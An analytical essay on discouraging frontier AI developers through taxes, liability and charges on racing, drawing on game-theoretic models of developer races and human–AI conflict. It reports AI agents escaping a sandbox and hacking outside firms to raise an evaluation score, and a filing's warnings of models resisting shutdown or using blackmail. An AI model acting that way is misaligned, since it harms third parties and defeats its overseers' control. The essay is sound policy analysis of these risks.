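# Reducing the incentives of frontier AI developers to build and release general models

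## What frontier developers gain from building general models

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, also have other businesses. These developers' main AI products are general models, which can do many kinds of task. The same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer chemistry questions. A narrow model does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays or forecasting the weather.

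Some people who worry about harm from general models want to reduce it by changing what frontier developers stand to gain or lose. Courts could make developers pay for damage, governments could tax them or attach conditions to their work, and customers could buy elsewhere. Such measures are called incentive levers. Whether a lever is strong enough to matter depends on what the developer would gain by going ahead anyway.

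### The decision as a sum

Development means training a model, and deployment means putting it to use. Deployment is public when the developer sells access to the model or gives it away, and internal when the developer's own staff use it.

Suppose that a developer builds whenever it expects to come out ahead. This is a simplification, since people disagree about whether money or belief moves these companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in order to sell shares to the public, the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) doubts the professed purpose. On the simple assumption, the developer builds a general model if

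R + S > C + K + T + E

For each term, the table gives its meaning, an invented value in billions of dollars, and the levers that act on it. Each later section covers levers on one term.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Revenue the developer expects from the model, after the cost of running it for customers | 12 | Customers who hold back or buy narrower products |
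| S | Strategic value of staying ahead of rivals | 4 | A charge on racing |
| C | Cost of training | 10 | Investors, who can make capital dearer |
| K | Cost of legal conditions, including the delay they cause | 1 | Conditions on training and release |
| T | Taxes | 1 | Taxes on profits, computing or data |
| E | Damages the developer expects to pay | 0.5 | Liability and insurance |

The left side comes to 16 and the right side to 12.5, so the developer gains 3.5 and builds. Any lever that adds more than 3.5 to its costs, or takes more than 3.5 from its revenue, stops the project. A smaller change is enough if the developer has another profitable use for the same engineers and chips. For example, if a set of narrow models would gain it 2, adding slightly more than 1.5 to the cost of the general model makes the narrow models more profitable.

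Timing matters too. The developer chooses twice, once before training and again before release, and by the second occasion it has spent C and cannot get it back. Suppose that K, T and E all fall due at release and that an unreleased model earns nothing. Release then brings in 16 against 2.5, a gain of 13.5. An extra cost of 4 would have stopped this project at the planning stage, but it comes nowhere near keeping the finished model off the market. (If the developer can collect part of S by using the model internally, it gives up less by not releasing, and the figure is lower.)

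S is the hardest term to estimate because most of the benefit of a lead over rivals comes later, from keeping customers who would otherwise leave and having a better tool for building the next model. Recent sales give some idea of how quickly customers' spending responds. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then barely grew for two months, in large part because GPT-6.2 disappointed, according to unnamed people cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 but only about 47% in the third, while OpenAI was releasing competitive models and cutting prices. Half a year of sales from two companies is weak evidence, but it fits the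 idea that a lead is valuable and doesn't last.

As for the better tool, Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models come to improve their own successors, though the filing doesn't say this in those words. More than 1,200 employees at several companies described the same pressure in a 2026 petition for an international framework to slow AI development, writing that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If they are right, S is large, and a developer might build even when R alone does not cover the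 costs.

### Harms and benefits that fall on other people

A developer deciding in this way counts only what it pays and what others pay it. It leaves out harms and benefits to people outside the decision, which economists call externalities. General models produce both kinds. Ignoring the harms makes a developer more inclined to build and release them, while ignoring the benefits makes it less inclined to.

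In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's development work therefore harmed outsiders before selling a product was even in question.

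A model could in principle do far more damage than any company could pay for, and the developer's calculation goes most wrong here. Suppose the model in the example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost $6 trillion. The expected harm is the probability times the size, or $6 billion. If the developer owns $500 billion and would lose all of it in the disaster, its own expected loss is a thousandth of that, or $0.5 billion, which is the E in the table. The other $5.5 billion falls on other people. The developer gains $3.5 billion, so it builds the model, even though everyone taken together is $2 billion worse off.

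People often benefit from a product by more than they pay for it, and the developer has no reason to count the difference. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The benefit to the other users adds to R only through advertising, if at all. Hindustan Times put OpenAI's advertising revenue at $3 billion a year at the current pace.

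This can make building too unattractive. Suppose the developer of a less dangerous model would pay in full for any harm the model did, and competition has forced prices down, so that R is 8 instead of 12 and users keep the other 4. The left side is now 12 and the right side is 12.5, so the developer does not build. Users lose a benefit of 4 because the developer would fall short by 0.5.

In the risky case, whether the model is a net gain for society as a whole depends on the sizes of the harm and the user benefit that the developer doesn't count. If the uncounted harm is 5.5 and the uncounted benefit is 4, the developer's gain of 3.5 becomes a gain of 2 for society. This figure needs two corrections. The tax, T, should be added back because the government receives the money, which raises the gain to 3. Any part of S that the developer wins only at a rival's expense should be subtracted. That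 part could be as much as 4, which would leave a loss of 1. Nobody knows the real values for a real model, but the argument for incentive levers requires that the harm developers ignore outweigh the benefit they ignore. Otherwise, the levers will stop models that people would have been better off having.

Most of the argument therefore rests on the possibility of very large harms. People fear these from general models in particular because nobody chooses a general model's abilities one at a time. A company that trains a model to be good at programming also gets a model that is good at breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic lists cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as possible misuses in its share filing, according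 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warns that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A narrow model, such as one that designs toxins, can also be dangerous, but it does not combine planning, persuasion, hacking and AI research.

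A share filing is odd evidence for any of this, because companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, and a risk's presence on the list is little evidence that it is likely. The filing is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everyone else. Lawsuits are included because shareholders could lose money from them, and Anthropic does warn that people harmed by its models could sue, which is E. Harm for which nobody can collect damages does not appear in the developer's accounts.

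### The money at stake in late 2026

AI companies usually describe their size by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on October 31, 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to a Reuters article on its filing, *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, published in Prothom Alo. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said on the record that it was already close to $50 billion at the end of September.

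Her statement helps check leaked figures. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The two numbers may have been calculated differently. OpenAI's measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap between the two companies is also uncertain.

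A fast-growing company's run rate is also much larger than the revenue it has booked. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on September 30, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its revenue over the twelve months to that date was about $35 billion, according to thezvi. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter, and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to one unnamed person cited by The Straits Times.

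Both companies made an operating loss that quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Most of its net loss of about $104 billion over nine months is an accounting effect of a rise in the value of notes it had issued to raise money. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to a single source that PYMNTS cites secondhand. OpenAI says it ended the quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover about twelve quarters of losses that size.

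Companies and investors accept losses like these because they expect to earn much more later. Anthropic's share price at its stock-market listing in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar claims, which is more than 18 times its run rate. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its run rate. Most of R and S therefore lies in the future, so a developer with hardly any profit today may still respond strongly to a measure that threatens its revenue in 2030.

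Neither company could pay for the computers out of revenue, and much of the money comes from larger technology firms that build data centres and rent them out. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of five of these firms at as much as $828 billion, using the top of every range: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives $720–740 billion for the first four alone, up from a little over $640 billion in the plans of January. All five except Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

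None of this measures C directly, because the data centres will last for years and serve customers as well as train models. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $14.4 billion higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but that increase also includes spending on things other than training.

Frontier developers' existing contracts bear more directly on their next decision. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. OpenAI's computing commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. These sums overlap with the technology firms' capital spending, since Amazon and Google are among the suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud computing agreements and must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft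 "regardless of actual usage".

A company in that position has, in effect, already spent much of C before it decides whether to train a particular model. It will count as a cost only what the chips could earn in another use, such as serving existing customers, so a model that would not have repaid its full cost may look worth building. Each new contract of this kind raises the cost that a court or government would have to impose to change the developer's decision.

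## The case for discouraging developers rather than relying on game-theoretic solutions

Raising the cost of building general models is one way to reduce the risk from them. Another is to use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to look for an arrangement that every player would keep to out of self-interest. The players might be humans and an AI system, or rival developers. The case for discouraging developers rests on the claim that either arrangement would be harder to achieve than making dangerous models a bad investment.

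### Bargaining with a misaligned AI

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that people didn't want it to have. Nobody knows how to prevent this reliably, so *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) asks whether the law could make cooperation the better choice even for a misaligned AI.

Their model treats humans as one player and AIs as the other. The AIs are moderately powerful, so they might escape human control but could also lose a fight. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. The AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The model requires only that the AIs act in whatever way best serves their own goals, so it doesn't matter whether they have feelings.

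| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI ignores the humans, they get 3,000 by ignoring it too and 5,000 by attacking. If the AI attacks, they get nothing by ignoring it and 1,000 by attacking. Whatever the AI does, the humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

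Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein get this order by assuming that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that a two-sided fight destroys more, and that attacking is better than defending.

They think current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The developer keeps that gain, but an AI that fights back could harm anyone, so most of the risk falls on other people. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help because it already expects humans to shut it down.

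Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. Suppose humans respect the right but still make the AI work for them, and that this gives humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI obeys because fighting would get it only 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Together they are dividing the 5,000 that a lone attacker would have got. Since the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, the arrangement can work only if the total is more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting the right, since they could gain by violating it later.

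Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the victim of a successful attack could not go to court. But a court could enforce small trades. For example, an AI could invent a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the deal. In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3. This is tiny compared with 5,000, but a side that attacks can't trade again, and after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001. Fines could also deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose.

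The trading must have no fixed end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each could keep its earlier gains and attack at that point. Expecting this, each would attack one trade sooner, and so on back to the start.

Both sides must also be patient. The model ignores discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones). Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discounting is heavy enough, no number of trades of the same size would be enough. If each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be worth more. Larger trades could make up for this.

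A more basic difficulty is that mutual attack remains stable even in the final version of the model. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contracts make peace possible, but each side will choose it only if it expects the other to do the same.

Humans and AIs might depend on each other heavily before any conflict arises. AIs could be running supply chains while people build power stations and repair data centres. Suppose a side that attacks alone then gets a payoff of only 2,500, because it has destroyed a partner it needed. Each side now does best by ignoring the other if the other ignores it, and by attacking if the other attacks. As with contracts, there are two stable outcomes, in which both sides ignore each other or both attack. Ignoring the other side is the better choice only for a side that is more than two-thirds sure the other will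 do the same.

This kind of peace may not last. If robots took over the repairs, the AI would lose less by destroying humans, and its payoff from attacking alone might rise to 3,500. It would then attack regardless of what humans did. Humans would expect this and attack too, so the peaceful outcome would no longer be stable. Worse, humans who saw the change coming would have a reason to attack before it arrived.

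Salib and Goldstein answer that people may stay useful for longer than most expect. An AI's time could become so valuable that it would benefit from leaving less valuable tasks to humans, even tasks it could do better itself. They concede that the most powerful AIs may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. They also argue that AIs are less likely than it seems to use their new rights to gather power for an attack.

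Their proposal therefore depends on an AI's power, its patience and its expectations about humans, which nobody could check with confidence beforehand. But they don't offer it as a substitute for prevention. They write that a law against creating such AIs until someone can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible", but set it aside because of political, geostrategic and practical barriers. Discouraging developers might avoid some of those barriers, since a government can make something expensive without having enough support to ban it.

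### Agreement between developers

The other game-theoretic approach is for rival developers to agree to slow down. The usual objection is that they are in a race, so each would gain by breaking the agreement. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that developers face these incentives. She starts with an arms race between two players who own 10 units each. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. A lone builder now expects to lose 1 unit on average, so neither player should build unless the other is going to.

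With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, it should do whatever the other player does. In a 2023 survey that Salib and Goldstein cite, AI researchers gave an average chance of about 19% that loss of control over AI leads to extinction or something similarly bad, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But the players in this game lose no more by being destroyed than by being robbed. If each lost 100 instead of 10 by being destroyed, holding back would be stable for both once the chance of destruction passed about 8%. Whether developers are trapped in an arms race therefore depends on how much worse they think extinction would be than losing to a rival.

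Grace also built a spreadsheet in which two players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and any safety work the player does is half as useful to the rival as to the player. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She says the models are flawed and the result is sensitive to the numbers, but they show that speeding up isn't always the best response to a rival who is racing.

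Grace's later essay, *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), is blunter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. Grace asks what exactly would stop these four if they decided together to pause, and why they couldn't also talk to China's leader. She mostly poses questions, and some of them have answers. Meta isn't represented among the four. Each company would want to check that the others had really stopped, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. But lawyers and inspectors deal with similar problems in other industries, so anyone who calls agreement impossible should be able to say which of these problems can't be solved.

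An explicit agreement may not be necessary. Grace points out that hardly anyone in any country pursues human cloning, though governments didn't coordinate this. People can hold back because they all see the same danger or fear disapproval. If AI developers could slow down as easily, it would be much harder to argue that levers are the more workable option.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for levers can be set out like this:

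1. There are only a few frontier developers.
2. These companies build a model when they expect to gain by it and don't when they expect to lose.
3. Laws and markets can change what they expect by enough to alter the decision.
4. This doesn't require anyone to have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want. Nor does it require rivals to trust each other, or anyone to trust an AI.

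If all four are true, discouraging developers looks more workable than either a bargain with AIs or an agreement between companies. Various people have argued for parts of this case. People on internet forums have proposed taxing AI profits so heavily that investors lose interest, and deliberately overregulating AI to gain time for safety research. Grace's 2022 essay is about slowing AI by any means, from public criticism to limits on computing power, and doesn't focus on profit.

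It is true for now that few companies can build at the frontier, because so few can pay for the computers. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits to having little evidence. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how many better models exist. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, as predicting that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If he is even roughly right, a lever that works on today's frontier developers will soon have to work on many more companies, including some with much less to lose. (Work could also move to other countries, which is a separate problem.)

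Law and markets will change developers' decisions only if the disincentives they create are large enough. Grace criticises people who worry about AI for treating the economic forces behind it as infinitely strong, so that any finite disincentive seems useless. She gives examples of valuable technologies that people delayed or neglected. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould could kill bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

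These cases show that a technology's value doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue it. They are less useful for judging how often deliberate restraint succeeds, because Grace chose technologies that advanced slowly. In the penicillin case, nobody had noticed the money to be made, whereas investors have noticed it in AI. Discouraging AI developers means overcoming incentives that are finite but probably much stronger than those in most of her examples.

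A court can award damages and a government can collect a tax without knowing how to align an AI, but they need some way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, or they will discourage both. Grace isn't troubled by this because she thinks badly designed rules usually slow things down anyway. Her answer is good for someone who wants all AI development to go slower, but not for someone who wants to keep the general models that do more good than harm. She also reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism would discourage the most careful companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first.

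### Profit and belief

The premise that developers build for gain is the most disputed of the four. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Grace notes that many people from the AI safety community have gone into advancing AI's capabilities, and that some run organisations doing so. Her list of people's reasons for not wanting to slow down includes the intellectual appeal of making a mind and the hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save their own lives. Someone with motives like these might keep building after it stopped being profitable. In the earlier example, the developer gained 3.5 by building. If its leaders would accept a loss of up to 5 to be first, a lever would have to reduce the payoff from building by more than 8.5 to deter them.

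The usual reply is that developers need investors' money, whatever they believe. OpenAI set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019 because it needed more capital than donors would give. OpenAI and Anthropic still can't cover their computing bills from revenue, so they depend on investors who expect to make money eventually. These investors have a lot of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to him and the rest of OpenAI's staff. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had full legal control of the company, but that gave it little power in practice when the money and the employees could go elsewhere.

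This reply is weaker for companies with other sources of income. Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising, and shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg because he holds most of the votes. But Meta's operations no longer cover its capital spending, and it can't sustain that indefinitely without outside money. It seems that some of these companies exist because of belief but can grow only as large as the expectation of profit allows. Removing the profit might leave a few believers still working, but with far fewer chips.

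A leader who was almost certain that the next model would kill everyone would have no reason to build it, whatever rivals did or investors wanted, so measures to change the developer's incentives would be unnecessary. Such measures matter more when a leader thinks disaster is unlikely, the company would bear only a small share of the losses, and the leader would change course if that share grew.

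### How a lever differs from a game

A lever changes payoffs, so in a broad sense it is another move in a game. Salib and Goldstein's contracts are also a legal change that alters what the players gain, so the use of incentives doesn't distinguish the two approaches.

Trade with AIs depends on predicting how an AI with unknown goals will behave. It keeps the peace only if the AI judges that trading is better than attacking, and if the AI judges otherwise, there may be no second attempt. Levers such as taxes and liability act earlier, on companies whose managers already respond to tax bills and court judgments. If they work, nobody has to bargain with a misaligned AI. An agreement between developers lasts only as long as each expects the others to comply, whereas a developer has to pay a tax or a damages award whatever its rivals do.

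Rivals still affect how large the lever has to be. In the earlier example, the strategic value of staying ahead, S, was 4, and an extra cost of 5 would have stopped the project. If the developer comes to believe that losing its lead would be a disaster for the company, S might rise to 8. The gain from building would then be 7.5, so an extra cost of 5 would no longer stop the project.

Governments have rivals too. If the United States won't burden its developers for fear of China, then levers still require some trust between rivals, in this case states. Grace suggests that if this fear were the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries do so, and the United States would agree. Otherwise, a supporter of levers has to show that governments would act alone or could reach agreement more easily than companies.

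### What a delay is worth

Discouraging developers doesn't align AI, even if it works perfectly. An AI that would have been uncontrollable this year will be just as uncontrollable if someone builds it in five years, unless people have learned how to control it in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs contract rights is meant for a situation where misaligned AIs exist anyway, so someone could support discouraging developers now and still want to keep contract rights in reserve.

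Grace thinks that even a couple of years' delay would be worthwhile. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can shift fast, as it did in February 2020. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model built today would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A three-year delay would lower the chance to about 7.3%. Whether that justifies three years without the model's benefits depends on how bad the catastrophe would be.

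The timing of the delay may matter as much as its length. Researchers might learn most by working with models that are nearly dangerous, in which case a year gained now is worth less than a year gained later. Money and hardware could also build up during a pause, making later progress faster and more abrupt. Grace finds these objections plausible and thinks they could go either way. They are a particular problem for levers such as taxes and liability rules, which take effect when a legislature passes them, and that may not be when researchers could best use the time.

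People could build narrow systems in the meantime. Grace suggests that those designed for medicine could deliver much of the progress against disease and ageing that people hope to get from more general ones, though she says that others disagree. If she is right, delaying general systems would mean giving up less of that progress than it seems.

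## How a charge on racing changes competition between developers

A charge large enough to stop a developer with no rivals may not stop one that fears being left behind. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 4. If both race, each gains only 2, because they spend more and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other gains 1.

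This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between humans and AIs, so both developers race and each gets a payoff of 2. Now suppose a government charges c to any developer that races.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 2 − c each | A 6 − c, B 1 |
| A holds back | A 1, B 6 − c | 4 each |

Without a charge, A gains 1 by racing if B races and 2 if B holds back. A charge below 1 is smaller than either gain, so both developers still race and each loses the amount of the charge.

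With a charge between 1 and 2, each developer does better by doing the opposite of the other. At 1.5, for example, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4.5 by racing and 4 by holding back, while one whose rival races gets 0.5 by racing and 1 by holding back. One developer therefore races and the other doesn't, and each would prefer to be the one that races. If neither can tell what the other will do, they may choose at random. At a charge of 1.5, the only stable probability of racing is one-half, so both race at once a quarter of the time.

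Once the charge is above 2, each developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hold back, get 4 each and pay no charge. They are better off than they were without the charge, so a developer might welcome a charge that its rivals had to pay too.

If the government charges only A, A holds back but B still races. With a charge of 3, A would get 3 by racing alone and −1 by racing against B, less than the 4 and 1 it would get by holding back. Since A holds back, B gets 6 by racing and only 4 by holding back. The charge reduces the number of racers from two to one, but it raises B's payoff from 2 to 6 and lowers A's from 2 to 1. This makes the world safer if the danger grows with the number of racers. It does much less if the danger depends on the least careful developer, which is now B.

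*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading developer sometimes pauses while the laggard sprints, even without a charge on racing. According to the column, this stops when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

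### A charge and a shared danger

Fear of a catastrophe may not discourage racing as a charge would. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows why, using a model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country can accelerate or keep to a more careful pace. If either accelerates, both face the extra danger.

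Suppose two countries are competing to build AGI, and getting it first is worth 10 to each while getting it second is worth 2. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a careful country has only a 25% chance against one that accelerates. Accelerating therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, whatever the other does. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so accelerating is worth a quarter of 8, or 2. In general, it is worth (0.5 − x)(W − L), where x is the careful country's chance of being first against an accelerating one, W is the value of being first and L is the value of being second.

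If the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 2, both accelerate. If it lowers payoffs by more, say 3, neither wants to accelerate first, because each gets 6 when both are careful and a lone accelerator gets 5. But once one country accelerates, both face the danger whatever the other does, and the other gets 3 by accelerating too and 1 by staying careful. So both countries accelerating is a stable outcome however large the danger is.

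A charge works better here because a country can avoid it by holding back. In this example, a charge of more than 2 on each country that accelerates would make holding back the better choice, even against a rival that accelerates.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the danger subtracts 1 from a country's payoff, so that accelerating is still worth 1 overall if its rival is careful. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will stay careful as long as doing so earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 1 more. A measure that reduces today's earnings from racing is therefore most effective while AGI seems far away. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a similar conclusion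 about punishing states that cheat on an agreement. When AGI seems close, there is little time left for punishment, and only measures tied to what happens after it arrives may still deter cheating.

### Close rivals and reckless ones

Developers also choose how careful to be. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which measures how bad losing is for a team compared with a disaster. At 0.4, losing is 40% as bad, and at 1 it is just as bad.

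Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader picks a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it by picking slightly less than s − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about s − 0.2 to the second team, since it gets the prize only if it avoids disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. So the second team does better by overtaking whenever es is more than 0.2. With enmity of 0.4, the leader can't pick a safety level above 0.5 without losing the race. With enmity of 1, the limit is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

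Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous because the best two are then likely to be closer together. Knowing more about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when they know nobody's capability, even their own, but an average of 0.33 when they know both teams' capabilities. This complicates a charge on racing, because officials would need to know how advanced each developer is, and publishing what they learned could make the race more dangerous. They could keep it confidential, but leaks are likely.

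Enmity between developers is partly about money. If the winner had to share its gains, losing would hurt less and teams would have less reason to cut safety. The windfall clause in the 2021 paper's title is a company's promise to give away much of any extraordinary profit. But some of the enmity is personal. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, describes a rivalry in which Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. If he is right, sharing the money would remove only part of each leader's reason to win.

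A single reckless developer may be enough to make the others reckless too. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players choose how loosely to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest player passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Any player with stricter restrictions can match the loosest player and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. As a result, all players have equally loose restrictions in every stable outcome where they don't choose at random.

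The strictest rules that can remain stable depend only on the player that most values winning compared with avoiding catastrophe. Reducing the prize for more cautious players therefore achieves nothing, but reducing it for the most reckless player makes stricter rules possible, at least until another player becomes the most reckless. Even then, having no restrictions remains stable, since a player that tightens its rules while everyone else stays loose only makes itself more likely to lose. A charge that rose as a player's rules became looser would be more reliable than a smaller prize because it would give each player a reason to tighten its rules whatever the others did.

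### Racing at a loss

Polborn finds that two rivals are more dangerous than three or more, because with more players each has less effect on who wins. His formula implies that this holds only if the most reckless player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. In a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed resources are spread over more developers, more of those resources go into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

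In the earlier paper, the only downside of safety restrictions is lost competitive strength, and only the loosest restrictions any player adopts matter. In the later paper, developers divide the same money and chips between speed and safety. This seems closer to how frontier developers work, since their safety and capability researchers need the same chips.

More surprisingly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that developers race even when achieving AGI has negative value for the developer that does it, counting the risk of catastrophe. This happens when the number of developers is above a critical level, below which the value is positive. Dziuda explains in an account from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

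Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every developer 20, whoever builds it, and that otherwise the winner gets 10. Building AGI is then worth 60% of 10 minus 40% of 20, or −2, so a developer with no rivals would stop without any charge. But if a rival is certain to build AGI when the developer doesn't, staying out is worth −8. Building is better by 6, so only a charge above 6, the expected value of the prize, will stop the developer.

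A developer's incentive to race depends on how much better it is to win than to let another developer win. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe leaves this difference at 6, because winning is then worth −10 and staying out is worth −16. Cutting the prize from 10 to 4 reduces the difference to 2.4. The difference can remain large even when a developer expects a net loss.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition pushes developers to deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss. It finds that making the winner share enough of the prize removes this region, and that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment beforehand.

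Adding rivals can make AGI a worse investment for every developer and still make them race harder, as the result on the number of developers shows. Competition therefore can't be relied on to reduce the risk by driving down prices and shrinking the prize. That would work only if competition made winning less valuable relative to losing, for example because customers could easily switch to whichever developer caught up. Even then, the benefit of a slower pace would have to outweigh the danger from having more developers.

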